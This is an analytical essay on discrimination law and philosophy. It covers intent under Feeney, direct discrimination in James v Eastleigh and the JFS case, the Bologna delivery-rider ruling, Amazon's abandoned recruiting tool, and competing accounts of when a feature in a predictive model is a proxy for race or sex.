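Legislators rarely announce that they want to exclude women, so courts infer aims from circumstances. The Court accepted that consequences as inevitable as these support a strong inference that legislators desired them, but added that "an inference is a working tool, not a synonym for proof". The law's history was evidence against such an aim. The law dated from 1896, when it covered only aging Civil War veterans and had little effect on anyone's prospects. Massachusetts extended it after later wars, and in 1943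 added women who served in auxiliary units. The preference also disadvantaged many men. Justice John Paul Stevens counted 1,867,000 disadvantaged men and 2,954,000 disadvantaged women, so men made up 39 percent of the total.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, replied that wanting to help one group does not rule out wanting to hold back another. Until 1971 the state had exempted jobs "especially calling for women", in practice mostly clerical ones. Marshall thought this showed that legislators had noticed the effect on women and had softened it only where women traditionally worked. The majority traced the exemption to an older practice of single-sex hiring that the preference had left in place. The majority's explanation is better, and in any case the exemption is stronger evidence of what legislators took for granted than of what they wanted. Marshall's other argument, that Massachusetts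 could have rewarded veterans with extra points or a temporary preference as other states did, is harder to answer. He would have required the state to prove that sex played no part in its choice.

Even a legislature that failed that test might not have aimed to exclude anyone. Suppose most veterans had been women, and the preference had kept men out of senior jobs. If legislators would then have switched to a points system, the sex of the people who lost out affected their decision, because they cared less about harm to women. The legal scholar Paul Brest called the racial version of this attitude selective sympathy and indifference, and the Court's test does not cover it. *Intent & Equal Protection* (1983) argues that *Feeney* left the intent standard "virtually useless" for detecting race and sex discrimination. That is too strong, since courts can still strike down rules that officials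 demonstrably designed to exclude people, but the criticism is fair for cases of indifference.

### Mental states and what makes discrimination wrong

Several philosophers agree with the Court that the discriminator's state of mind is central. Richard Arneson locates the wrong in unwarranted animus or prejudice. Larry Alexander, in his early work, located it in bias, the judgment that some kinds of people matter less than others. Eidelson locates it in disrespect, which is a failure to give due weight to a person's interests or to their standing to run their own life. Disrespect doesn't require hatred, and it explains why the secretly sexist employer acted wrongly even though the victim ended up better off.

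Eidelson's theory supports a broader test than the one in *Feeney*. Legislators who would have changed the law if it had disadvantaged men instead gave women's interests too little weight, which is disrespectful even if they did not aim to exclude women. Someone can therefore think that mental states are central to discrimination and still think that the Court chose the wrong mental state.

T. M. Scanlon argues against making intentions central to whether an act is permissible. Suppose two legislators vote for the same veterans' preference, one to thank soldiers and the other to keep women out. Each ought to consider how the law would help veterans and burden everyone else, and those facts are the same for both. The second legislator's reason reflects badly on the legislator, but voting for the law is permissible if the law is justified. Scanlon allows that reasons can matter indirectly,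 for example by changing what an act means to the people it affects. This exception covers a good deal of discrimination. A woman who learns that a vote was meant to keep women in a lower position has learned something about her standing in the state, even if the law itself is defensible.

Hellman also focuses on what acts mean, but she thinks their meaning depends on social context rather than on the agent's state of mind, so people can demean others without intending to. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) she holds that the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on these grounds is especially likely to express denigration, and so to demean them. Lippert-Rasmussen explains the wrong of discrimination by the harm it does, without appealing to intention or expression.

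On a harm theory, the main question about the veterans' preference is how much women lost compared with what veterans would have lost under a points system. Hellman would ask whether the law demeans women, which is less clear, because rewarding soldiers does not normally insult civilians. The secretly sexist employer is a difficult case for both theories, since he caused no lasting harm and hid his contempt. His case is the best evidence that mental states matter in their own right, though it doesn't show that they are all that matters.

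### A model trained only for accuracy

Hellman reads *Feeney* as implying that a neutral trait is a proxy for a protected one only if someone chose it because of its connection to the protected trait. Since training selects features because they predict the target, on this theory there are "no (or almost no) proxies in the machine learning context". The exception is when a person deliberately directs a system to exclude people with a protected trait. Hellman leaves open whether some of a model's computations resemble acting for a reason closely enough to count.

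The aim test could still apply to a statistical model, even though a model has no motive, because a court could treat the model as a tool that somebody decided to use. The Massachusetts civil service examination had no motive either. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), on which *Feeney* relied, the Court upheld a job test that white candidates passed more often than Black candidates, because nobody had shown that racial discrimination influenced its adoption. *Feeney* also covers decisions to keep a rule. A company that retrains its model every year and reviews the approval rates makes a new decision each time, and a court can ask for the company's reasons.

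The comparison between a model and an ordinary rule is weaker on authorship, because nobody drafts the weight that a model gives to a postcode. The Court could look up when the veterans' preference was drafted and for whose benefit, but the people who built a model may all truthfully say that they wanted accuracy.

That answer also makes a hidden aim much harder to prove. The Court said that if a law's impact had no plausible neutral explanation, the impact itself would show that the law was not really neutral. A fitted model's impact nearly always has a neutral explanation, namely accuracy. A lender who wanted to exclude Black applicants could choose a target likely to have that result, then defend the model on the ground that it predicts the target accurately.

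Hellman's point therefore does not show that the aim test is mistaken about the wrong it is meant to identify. The two postcode lenders ran the same model, but only one of them had set out to exclude Black borrowers. If the test were the whole of discrimination law, however, the law would not reach most unjustified disparities once fitted models replaced written rules. An applicant whom a model refuses for no good reason loses the same loan whether or not anyone intended it. Disparate impact rules exist for such cases, and they need a justification that does not depend on anyone's aim.

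### Narrowing a gap on purpose

The aim test also applies to people who want to reduce disparities. Suppose a lender can choose between two equally accurate models, each of which approves 100 applicants, 90 of whom will repay. The first approves 80 white and 20 Black applicants, and the second approves 70 white and 30 Black applicants. A designer picks the second because it narrows the racial gap, knowing that ten fewer white applicants will get loans.

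A literal reading of *Feeney* favors the designer, who would gladly have approved the additional Black applicants without turning any white applicants away. The loss to white applicants is therefore a foreseen side effect and not the aim. But the same reasoning would excuse a designer who picks the first model out of fondness for white people and regrets its effect on Black applicants, and hardly anyone would accept that excuse. A test that condemns such favoritism has to cover the aim of benefiting a racial group as well as the aim of harming one, and it then covers both designers. Any moral difference between them must have some other basis. Eidelson could say that the designer who favors white people undervalues Black applicants, while a person worried about a gap need not undervalue anyone.

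American courts have faced the same problem in school admissions. In 2023 the Supreme Court essentially ended race-based affirmative action at universities. *The Magnet School Wars and the Future of Colorblindness* (Starr, 2024) discusses what may come next. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, had replaced its entrance test in 2020 with a policy that emphasized grades and considered applicants' economic background and where they lived. Nobody considered an applicant's race, but the school board had acted partly because the old system admitted so few Black and Hispanic students. Coalition for TJ sued, alleging discrimination against Asian American applicants. It won in the district court in 2022 and lost on appeal in 2023. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024, which left the policy in place. Bhabha, Hartz and colleagues (2024) note that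 the policy was formally race-neutral but was meant to increase diversity and did.

Starr distinguishes two principles. Means-colorblindness forbids classifying individuals by race, even for a good purpose, and she accepts that it is settled law. Ends-colorblindness would make any race-related goal suspect, even if no one's race enters into any decision. She argues against it partly because the harms that courts associate with racial classification, such as stereotyping and stigma, do not arise when a school merely replaces a test. The principle would also threaten many ordinary policies. Title VII's disparate-impact rule, for example, requires employers to think about how their practices affect racial groups, and during the COVID-19 pandemic officials considered racial disparities when planning vaccine distribution.

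Hellman cites the legal scholar Brian Fitzpatrick for the opposing view. *Disparate Impact and the Use of Racial Proxies in Post-MCRI Admissions* (Owen and Barbour, 2007) takes a similar position on Michigan's ban on racial preferences at public universities, arguing that it also forbids using socioeconomic status as a racial proxy. The strongest argument for this position is consistency. In *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), the Supreme Court ruled against Alabama for redrawing Tuskegee's boundaries to remove nearly all the city's Black voters, even though the new map did not mention race. If officials' purpose can turn a neutral map into racial discrimination, then the purpose of including people of a particular race seems to make a school's neutral policy racial as well.

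Defenders of the school can answer that Alabama's purpose was to take away Black people's votes, and that this is worse than wanting a more diverse school. But they must then distinguish good racial aims from bad ones, and defining discrimination by the decisionmaker's aim does not by itself supply that distinction. *Discrimination by Proxy*, a Federalist Society panel that included both Fitzpatrick and Starr, noted that some lower courts scrutinize such purposes severely while others defer to claims of benign intent.

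Hellman avoids the problem by giving intentions no special status. She imagines a college that favors applicants whose parents did not graduate from college, in order to admit more Black and Latino students. In her view, the law should not treat this as a racial preference, because selecting first-generation students is much less likely to denigrate anyone than selecting by race. Her theory has an awkward consequence, though, when the aim is to exclude. Suppose a lender discovers that Black applicants in its area mostly use one phone network, and refuses that network's customers in order to keep Black people out. Selecting borrowers by phone network has no demeaning social meaning, so on her account the network may not count as a proxy for race, despite the lender's purpose.

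In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim thinks scholars should ask whether correcting a model for racial bias discriminates against white people at all before they look for a justification. Many assume that it does. Several models may predict equally well but disagree about individuals, so there is no single correct model that a correction takes away from anyone. A designer who notices that the training data underrepresent Black people and collects more, or who replaces a poorly chosen target, has thought about race without classifying any applicant by it. Kim accepts that some other corrections are probably illegal, and treats the use of race when making predictions as a gray area.

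Kim's argument is persuasive when the designer is correcting an error. A designer who fixes unrepresentative data would have the same reason to do so whichever group the data misrepresented. The choice between the lender's two models is more difficult, because neither contains a mistake and the racial gap is the only reason to prefer the second. Kim's argument shows that a white applicant whom only the first model would have approved had no right to that model. But the applicant can still object to the designer's reasons, because the lender would have approved the loan if the designer had not been thinking about race, and Kim's argument does not answer that objection.

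### The memorandum of July 2025

The US Attorney General, Pam Bondi, took the opponents' side in a memorandum of July 29, 2025. The Justice Department's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) treats a neutral criterion as an unlawful proxy if an organization selects it because it correlates with a protected characteristic, or uses it with the intent to "advantage or disadvantage" people based on one. Because it includes advantage, this test is broader than the wording of *Feeney*, which concerns adverse effects. The guidance's examples include recruiting in particular areas because of their racial makeup and requiring job applicants to show "cultural competence" as a way of assessing their ethnic background.

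The memorandum also contradicts Hellman's conclusion about first-generation students. The department advises that a scholarship program must not target them to increase participation by particular racial groups, although the same preference could be lawful if adopted for another reason. The department calls this recommendation non-binding, and the memorandum gives the department's reading of the law, not a court's. Still, the department warns that "intent to influence demographic representation risks violating federal law", and it lists practices that could lead an organization to lose its federal grants.

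A university that uses a statistical model in admissions would find it difficult to follow all of this advice at once. The department recommends that organizations rigorously evaluate whether neutral criteria are proxies for race before adopting them, which requires examining how the criteria relate to race. Suppose the university finds that its model relies on postcodes and admits few Black applicants as a result. If it keeps the postcodes for their accuracy, it has the kind of neutral reason that the memorandum asks organizations to document. If it removes them in order to admit more Black applicants, it intends to influence demographic representation. It would be safer if its reason for removing them were that they measure academic ability poorly, although the resulting model would be the same.

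## The Eastleigh swimming pool: discrimination without a discriminatory motive

Under British law, a rule can discriminate directly even if the people who adopted it only wanted to help the poor. Courts do not look for the kind of aim that *Feeney* requires. The leading case, the House of Lords' decision in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), arose from a dispute over 75 pence.

### Free swimming for pensioners

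Eastleigh's council let people who had reached state pension age swim free at its leisure center. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. When Mr. and Mrs. James went swimming there, both aged 61, she got in free and he had to pay 75 pence. He complained under the Sex Discrimination Act 1975, which forbade treating people less favorably on the ground of their sex.

The Court of Appeal sided with the council. It reasoned that the council wanted to help people whose income had probably fallen when they retired, whether they were men or women, and that this was the ground of the decision. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reversed by three votes to two. Lord Bridge asked whether Mr. James would have received the same treatment as his wife but for his sex, and thought the answer was obviously yes. In a passage quoted in the case summary *Result Decides Discrimination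 not Motive*, he called "pensionable age" a "convenient shorthand expression" for 60 in a woman and 65 in a man. It could make no difference, he said, whether the council used the shorthand or spelled it out. Spelled out, the rule was:

free entry if (woman and age ≥ 60) or (man and age ≥ 65)

If a clerk had recorded whether each swimmer had reached pension age in a column headed "pensioner" and then deleted the column for sex, every swimmer would still have paid the same price, because the law defined pension age differently for men and women. At Berkeley, sex influenced which department people chose, but it was not part of the definition of a department.

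The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of E) v Governing Body of JFS* (2009), a later case about school admissions, reviews the judges' disagreement. Lord Griffiths, dissenting, said that the council charged Mr. James because he was not a pensioner and could presumably afford 75 pence. He added that making women retire earlier was itself discriminatory and left them worse off than men at 60, and he did not accept that free swimming to make up for this was necessarily sex discrimination too. Lord Lowry, also dissenting, thought that a "ground" is a reason for which someone acts, so he asked whether Mr. James's sex had been a consideration in the council's decision.

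That argument is reasonable for women in general, but Mr. James might have been retired and poor while his wife earned a good salary. The council could have asked people about their income, but instead it used a rule that treated sex as rough evidence of need.

### Two routes to direct discrimination

The majority in *James* relied on a case from the previous year. Birmingham's selective grammar schools had fewer places for girls than for boys, so girls needed higher marks to get in. The House of Lords held that the city council had discriminated directly, even though it bore girls no ill will and had merely failed to correct an old imbalance. Lord Goff pointed out that if motive mattered, an employer could defend himself by saying that he turned women away to please his customers or to save money.

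In the JFS case, Lord Mance explained that direct discrimination can arise in two ways. In the first, a decisionmaker applies a criterion inherently based on the protected attribute, like the pension age in Eastleigh, and the decisionmaker's state of mind is irrelevant. In the second, the criterion looks neutral or is unclear, but the affected person's race or sex influences the decision. Lady Hale's example is an employer who claims to select on merit but favors one race, perhaps unconsciously. A court then has to work out what influenced the employer.

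Lord Phillips illustrated the second route with a shopkeeper who tells a fat Black man, "I do not serve people like you." A court needs to know whether the shopkeeper refused him for being fat or for being Black. Once it knows he was refused for being Black, it does not matter why the shopkeeper objects to Black customers. Courts therefore examine people's minds only to find out which fact the decision depended on.

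### A school that asked about descent

JFS, formerly the Jews' Free School, was a state-funded school in London with more applicants than places. It gave priority to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi recognized as Jewish. A child qualified if his mother was Jewish by descent through the female line, or had converted by Orthodox standards before his birth. The school rejected a boy known as M. His father was Jewish, but his mother was Italian and had converted through a non-Orthodox synagogue.

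The law let faith schools select pupils by religion but not by ethnic origin, so the outcome depended on which the school had done. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that it had discriminated directly on ethnic grounds. The school's religious motive was sincere, and several judges stressed that nobody was accusing the school of racism in the ordinary sense. But the school had refused M a place because he was not descended, through his mother, from a particular people. Lady Hale noted that the school was indifferent to what its pupils believed and would admit an atheist whose mother qualified.

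Lord Hope, dissenting, asked why the Chief Rabbi's office had acted as it did. He imagined two children, each with a great-grandmother in the female line who had converted to Judaism. The first child's family has been secular for generations, but the great-grandmother converted in an Orthodox synagogue. The second child's family is observant, but the great-grandmother converted in a non-Orthodox synagogue. The office would recognize only the first child as Jewish, which suggested to Lord Hope that its test was religious and took no account of ethnicity. His example shows that religion mattered, but conversion made a difference only for people whose maternal line was not already Jewish, so the rule still depended on descent. Lord Clarke answered that a decision can have two grounds, and that here the religious ground was itself based on an ethnic one.

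Both cases therefore separate the but-for question from Lord Hope's "reason why". But for his sex, Mr. James would have swum for free, and M would have had priority if his maternal line had been different. The council gave need as its reason, and the school gave religious law.

As in *Bostock*, the answer to a but-for question can depend on what we hold fixed. If we let height change along with sex, even the rule against employees under 5 feet 10 inches could count as direct discrimination, because a shorter woman would probably have been taller as a man. This ambiguity did not arise in *James*, because changing a 61-year-old's sex changes their pension age by definition. Lord Phillips did not find the but-for test helpful and preferred to ask which facts the decisionmaker had treated as decisive.

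### The argument that some models discriminate directly

Most writers on algorithms have assumed that the relevant law is indirect discrimination, because a model has no motives and its designers usually leave out race and sex. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that this focus is both legally mistaken and undesirable, because some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination. All three later worked with the computer scientist Hilde Weerts on a test for the clearest cases, published in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024). The test applies the first of Lord Mance's routes by requiring that the model contain a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute and use that criterion to someone's disadvantage.

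Pregnancy is the simplest example in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025). In *Dekker*, the European Court of Justice held that a decision based on pregnancy was a decision based on sex. A hiring model that marked down pregnant applicants would apply the same criterion, even if its designers had deleted sex from the data and did not know what the model was doing. Sargeant and Magnusson also list the pension age and, in the past, marriage among the features that British courts have treated as equivalent to a protected attribute. They conclude that removing the attribute itself does not protect a company from liability.

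The link may also arise only when a model combines several features, so developers can miss it. But a link alone is not enough. A face-recognition program could probably infer people's skin color from their photographs, but as Weerts and colleagues point out, this does not show that it uses skin color to anyone's disadvantage.

### What the classification changes

A company can defend indirect discrimination by showing that its practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, but direct discrimination usually has no such defence. Weerts and colleagues imagine a ride-hailing company whose face-recognition system makes more mistakes with some groups of drivers. The company could argue that the system is the only feasible way to keep passengers safe. That argument could help defend a claim of indirect discrimination, but it would normally be irrelevant if the discrimination were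 direct.

Companies are most likely to defend a model by arguing that it is accurate. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) gives the example of an employer that trains a model on applicants who went on to do well at the company. The model favors people who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports, which leads it to reject more women. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker thinks that an accurate model will often pass the proportionality test, because no human method would be as effective. Kelly-Lyth replies that doing well meant getting promoted by managers who may have favored men, so the model may accurately predict only those managers' bias. She thinks courts could require the employer to explain why the favored traits matter for the job. Even on Hacker's view, an employer should not use a biased model if it can reasonably obtain a less biased one that works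 as well.

None of this matters if the discrimination is direct. Until 2012, European insurers could charge men and women different premiums when the statistics supported it. The European Court of Justice ended the practice even though, as Sargeant and Magnusson note, sex can be relevant to risk. By that standard, a score that predicted equally well for both sexes could still be unlawful.

The difference in defences also gives employers an odd incentive to automate biased decisions. Kelly-Lyth notes that when managers' unconscious bias affects employment decisions, the people who lose out have a claim for direct discrimination. If the employer instead lets a model trained on those managers' evaluations decide, and the women it rejects can claim only indirect discrimination, the employer has gained a defence by automating the bias. This is a good reason to take the argument of *Directly Discriminatory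 Algorithms* seriously, though it does not show that the model's decisions meet the legal definition.

However, broadening the definition of direct discrimination also restricts efforts to help disadvantaged groups. British law forbids favoring any group on the ground of race, including a disadvantaged one, unless Parliament has made an exception. If a feature counts as equivalent to race, a designer generally may not use it to help Black applicants either. Lord Phillips thought the lack of a defence in JFS's case might be a defect in the law. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment*, two of the four dissenters, Lords Hope and Walker, would still have ruled against the school for indirect discrimination, because it had not shown that its policy was proportionate. The other two would have let it keep the policy.

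After losing in the Court of Appeal, JFS adopted a test of religious practice that took account of synagogue attendance and Jewish education. Lord Phillips expected children who passed it would probably have Jewish mothers too. But because the new test was based on practice, he classed it as indirect discrimination, which the school could try to justify.

### The riders of Bologna

An Italian court had to classify a real ranking algorithm. Piccininni's (2022) case study, also titled *Counterfactual fairness*, describes a food delivery platform that sorted its riders into three groups. Each Monday, shift booking opened at 11:00 for the top group, 15:00 for the middle group and 17:00 for the bottom group. One rider testified that riders in the top group could get up to 40 hours of work, while those in the bottom group could get only one or two.

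A rider's group depended on two scores. The participation score reflected how often the rider had booked shifts at busy times, such as weekend evenings. The reliability score fell when a rider did not log in from the right area within 15 minutes of the start of a booked shift. Three unions sued in December 2019, arguing that the system penalized riders who went on strike.

The company replied that the algorithm was blind to the reasons for an absence. On December 31, 2020, the court of Bologna ruled against the company and classed the system as indirect discrimination. Treating all absences alike disadvantaged riders who had stayed away for legitimate reasons, including illness and caring for a child as well as strikes. The blindness was also a choice. When a rider had an accident at work or the app failed, the platform adjusted the scores so that the rider lost nothing, and it could have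 done the same for strikes. (It had already stopped using the system by the time of the ruling, which was open to appeal.)

The company never told the court exactly how the algorithm worked. The judge did not need to know, because the evidence showed that missing a shift lowered a rider's score and that striking meant missing shifts. The link between striking and a lower score would have been harder to establish for a model that combined hundreds of features.

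Piccininni argues that the court's reasoning closely matches Kusner and colleagues' criterion. The court compared a striking rider's rank with the rank the same rider would have had without striking. It let attendance change as well, refusing to consider a rider who joined a strike and still turned up for work. This is the version of the but-for question that lets height change along with sex, and the court still called the discrimination indirect. A causal effect of this kind can therefore show that a practice discriminates, but not that it does so directly.

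### How exact must the match be?

An obvious objection to Adams-Prassl and colleagues is that few features match a protected group exactly. In *JFS*, Lady Hale observed an "exact correspondence" between the criterion and the trait, as in *James*, where every woman between 60 and 64 swam free in Eastleigh and every man of that age paid. Postcode matched race far less closely in the lender's case, since the lender refused some white applicants and approved some Black ones.

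But courts have not always insisted on an exact match, as a comparison of the rules shows.

| Rule | Does it disadvantage only people with the trait? | Does it disadvantage everyone with the trait? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free swimming at pension age, for people aged 60 to 64 | Yes, only men | Yes | Direct |
| Refusing to hire pregnant women | Yes, only women | No, most women are not pregnant | Direct |
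| A benefit for married couples, when same-sex couples could not marry | No, also unmarried heterosexual couples | Yes | Direct |
| A lower ranking for missed shifts | No, also riders who overslept | Yes, every striker with a booked shift | Indirect |
| A minimum height of 5 feet 10 inches | No, also short men | No, some women are tall enough | Indirect |

An exact match in one direction was enough for pregnancy and for marriage. It was not enough in Bologna, although the ranking fits the same pattern as the marriage rule. The cases come from different legal systems, but Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that even the European Court of Justice has approached inherently discriminatory criteria intuitively and sometimes inconsistently. So a developer cannot tell whether a feature is inherently discriminatory by measuring how well it predicts sex. The match has to come from something firmer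 than a correlation, such as a legal definition or a biological fact, and most features that models use have no such connection to race or sex.

A defender of the argument could point out that human discriminators don't need an exact match either. An employer who guesses applicants' sex from their names and rejects those he takes for women will make some mistakes, but he still discriminates directly. Lord Mance confirmed in the JFS case that a mistaken belief about someone's race or sexual orientation is no defence. If a model predicts applicants' sex from their browsing histories with 95 percent accuracy, and marks down those it classifies as women, it seems arbitrary to excuse this because of the 5 percent it gets wrong. The comparison is fair, but it relies on the second route to direct discrimination, since the employer discriminates directly because he believes he is rejecting women.

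### No state of mind to examine

The second route is difficult to apply to a model, because a model has no mental processes for a court to investigate. Weerts and colleagues leave it out of their framework for this reason. Judges have dealt with unconscious bias case by case, asking whether the facts suggest that race influenced a particular person. Their rulings contain no general test that could apply to software.

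One reply is that the law does not require the employer to be aware of the bias. Lady Hale said that an employer who unconsciously selects by race "may not realise that he is doing so", and held that he discriminates all the same. But the employer in her example has seen the applicants and formed some impression of their race. A model might reproduce his decisions from the applicants' hobbies and previous jobs without forming any such impression, and the court in *JFS* did not decide whether that would be discrimination.

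The first route avoids the problem, since the House of Lords needed to know only what Eastleigh's rule was, not what its councillors were thinking. The rule was short, and a model's criteria are harder to discover, but that is no reason to think a model cannot apply a discriminatory criterion.

Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, offer a rival account that would narrow even the first route. In their view, a person discriminates directly by treating someone badly and regarding that person's protected attribute as a factor in favor of doing so. Indirect discrimination lacks this attitude but disproportionately disadvantages a group. They reject defining direct discrimination as intentional discrimination, or as singling someone out by a protected attribute instead of a neutral criterion.

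A fitted model does not, at least in the ordinary sense, have the attitude of regarding something as a factor in favor of a decision. On this account, most algorithmic discrimination would therefore be indirect unless the people using the model had that attitude themselves. The account explains well why the lender who chose postcodes to exclude Black borrowers differs from the one who only wanted accuracy. It also avoids the uncertainty about how exact a match has to be.

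The reason-based definition is harder to apply to Eastleigh. If the council thought only about pensioners, it did not regard being a man as a reason to charge Mr. James, and the discrimination looks indirect. If the sign had said "60 for women, 65 for men", the council would plainly have counted his sex against him. Campbell and Smith could answer that councillors who knew what "pensionable age" meant were already doing so. But that answer depends on what the councillors knew. If they had copied the phrase from another town's price list without knowing that the ages differed, Mr. James would still have paid 75 pence because the rule set a higher age for men. Lord Bridge's test gives him a claim whether or not the councillors knew. A company that buys a model without knowing what it has learned is in much the same position as councillors who copied the phrase.

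## A hiring model that marked down women's colleges: when a feature stands in for sex

The pension age in Eastleigh could stand in for sex because the law set it separately for men and women. Most items on a résumé are less closely tied to sex, yet people call many of them proxies too. As *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* points out, it is "far from obvious" how to define a racial proxy, and each proposed remedy relies on some assumption about how race relates to the features. Proxies for sex raise the same difficulty. The usual example is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then abandoned.

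### Amazon's recruiting tool

Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five anonymous sources who knew the project. Amazon's engineers began work in 2014, and a team in Edinburgh grew to about a dozen people. They built 500 models, each for a specific kind of job and location, and taught each one to recognize some 50,000 terms from past résumés, which covered ten years and came mostly from men.

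By 2015 Amazon realized that the tool treated men and women differently when rating candidates for technical jobs. A résumé lost points if it contained the word "women's", for example in the name of a chess club. Graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name, also got lower ratings. The tool favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. The company edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but they could still have found other ways to sort candidates by sex.

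Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people, with results that seemed almost random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

Philosophers usually discuss a simpler, hypothetical case. In Hellman's version, the colleges are Wellesley and Smith, and nobody uses them deliberately to exclude women. We can also stipulate how well their graduates did in the job. Nobody has published such figures for Amazon, and if the tool's results were close to random, attending one of the colleges may not have predicted anything. The discussion below is about the hypothetical employer unless it mentions Amazon.

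### Strong correlation

On the simplest account, a feature is a proxy for sex if it correlates strongly with sex. Suppose an employer has records of 100 men and 100 women, and 20 of the women and none of the men went to women's colleges. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect match, the correlation between attending a women's college and being a woman is only 0.33, because most of the women did not attend one. For the lender with two postcodes, the correlation between postcode and race is 0.50.

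In another of Hellman's examples, the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information, but the insurer's model uses membership in an online support group for people with a particular genetic disease. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants carry the gene, and the group has five members: four carriers and the husband of one of them. The correlation between membership and the gene is 0.24.

On this account, therefore, the postcode is the best proxy and the support group the worst, although the college and the support group seem much clearer cases of proxies. A cutoff low enough to include all three would also include many other features, such as height, which correlates with sex far more strongly than attending a women's college does. A minimum-height rule would then be as suspect as a rule against hiring women, and little would remain of the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

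### Predictive power that comes from the protected trait

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, add the condition that a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group is proxy discrimination only if its usefulness derives "at least in part" from that disproportionate harm. Firms used to meet this condition on purpose, for instance by refusing to serve Black neighborhoods (redlining). But a firm can also meet it unwittingly if the protected trait helps predict what the firm cares about and the firm has no better data.

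To test whether a feature is a proxy for a trait, one controls for the trait by comparing people who share it. If the feature no longer predicts the outcome, it is a proxy. In Prince and Schwarcz's example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns to make genetic tests for cancer risk more available to African Americans. Membership would probably no longer predict claims among people with the same genetic risk, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It is not a proxy for race, even if most of those who pay more are Black, because it would still predict claims among people of the same race.

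Suppose that 60 of the hypothetical employer's 100 men and 40 of its 100 women succeeded in the job. The result of the test then depends on how many of the 20 graduates of women's colleges succeeded.

| | If 8 of the 20 succeeded | If 6 of the 20 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates of women's colleges (20) | 40% | 30% |
| All other employees (180) | 51% | 52% |
| All other women (80) | 40% | 43% |

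If 8 of the women's college graduates succeeded, a model trained without data on sex will associate attending a women's college with a chance of success 11 percentage points lower. Among women, attending one makes no difference, so it predicts failure only because everyone who attended is a woman. If 6 succeeded, the gap is 22 points overall and 12.5 points among women. A little under half of the 22-point gap then comes from sex, and the rest comes from something about the colleges or from chance.

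Hellman takes Prince and Schwarcz to mean that the feature's predictive power must come only from the protected trait. On that reading, the college stops being a proxy if 6 graduates succeeded. This seems arbitrary, because the answer would depend on two people's careers and the employer would benefit from the graduates' poorer record. Prince and Schwarcz's phrase "at least in part" avoids this problem, because it makes the college a proxy in both cases.

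They expect models to find such features whenever the law bars them from using a predictive trait and nothing else in the data captures the trait's predictive information more directly. If the obvious proxies are banned, a model will turn to less obvious ones, as Amazon's engineers also had reason to fear. As one remedy, they suggest requiring models that isolate the predictive power of the other features. Such a model would not mark the graduates down in the first case and would mark them down by 12.5 points in the second, but the employer would have to record everyone's sex to build it.

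Neither reading covers the lender's postcodes. They predicted repayment equally well for Black and white borrowers, so controlling for race changes nothing. Hellman makes the same objection about a bank whose model relies on zip codes, which predict repayment largely because they correlate with wealth and income. Prince and Schwarcz could reply that this is ordinary disparate impact, in which the link to race is a coincidence. But the link between postcode and race is no coincidence where landlords and banks kept Black families out of the North. Weerts and colleagues give an example of a link that is coincidental. If education both enlarges people's vocabulary and makes them less religious, a hiring model that rewards a large vocabulary will disadvantage religious applicants.

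### A history of injustice

Hellman once proposed, and then criticized, an account that fits the postcodes better, on which a feature is a proxy for a trait if the two correlate because of past discrimination or injustice. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson defends a related view in *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2024; published in full in 2025). Johnson argues that whether a model uses a proxy depends on whether discrimination against the protected group explains why the model selects the people it does. The feature and the trait need not correlate today. Hellman reports that Johnson calls the usual focus on correlation "a red herring".

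The postcodes count as proxies on this account because of how the two areas became segregated. The women's college probably does too, since many such colleges opened when others refused to admit women. The support group does not, because people with a genetic disease would want to meet others who have it even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

Dropping the correlation requirement has an odd result. Suppose banks redlined a district decades ago, its houses decayed for lack of loans, and white families have since replaced its Black residents. A bank's model now refuses applicants from the district because houses there are worth little. Past discrimination against Black people explains the refusals, so the postcode may still be a proxy for race, even though everyone it harms is white. These applicants may have a good complaint, but it is hard to see how the bank has treated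 them worse because of race.

### On purpose, or about something

The subtitle of Johnson's paper, "Proxies aren't intentional, they're intentional", plays on two meanings of "intentional". In ordinary speech, it means "on purpose". Philosophers also use "intentionality" to mean being about something. The word "Paris" is about a city, and the belief that it is raining is about the weather. A memory that comes back on its own is intentional only in the second sense, because it is about a past event but nobody recalled it on purpose.

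Johnson rejects theories based on the decisionmaker's aims as "overly intellectual" and theories based on correlation as "overly deflationary". She thinks a model can reason with proxies in two other ways. A neutral-looking feature may itself be about the protected group. Or the model may build an explicit representation of the group from other features, in which case she thinks it discriminates in the ordinary way.

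In the first case the model needs no purpose, and nothing in it has to represent women. Many philosophers of language hold a similar view of names. A child who knows almost nothing about Aristotle can still talk about him, because the child learned the name from people whose use of it traces back to him. In the same way, a feature's history could determine what the feature is about. It would follow that two lenders could run identical software on identical data and only one of them use a proxy, because discrimination caused the segregation in one town and not in the other. Finding out which lender used the proxy would require studying the towns rather than the code.

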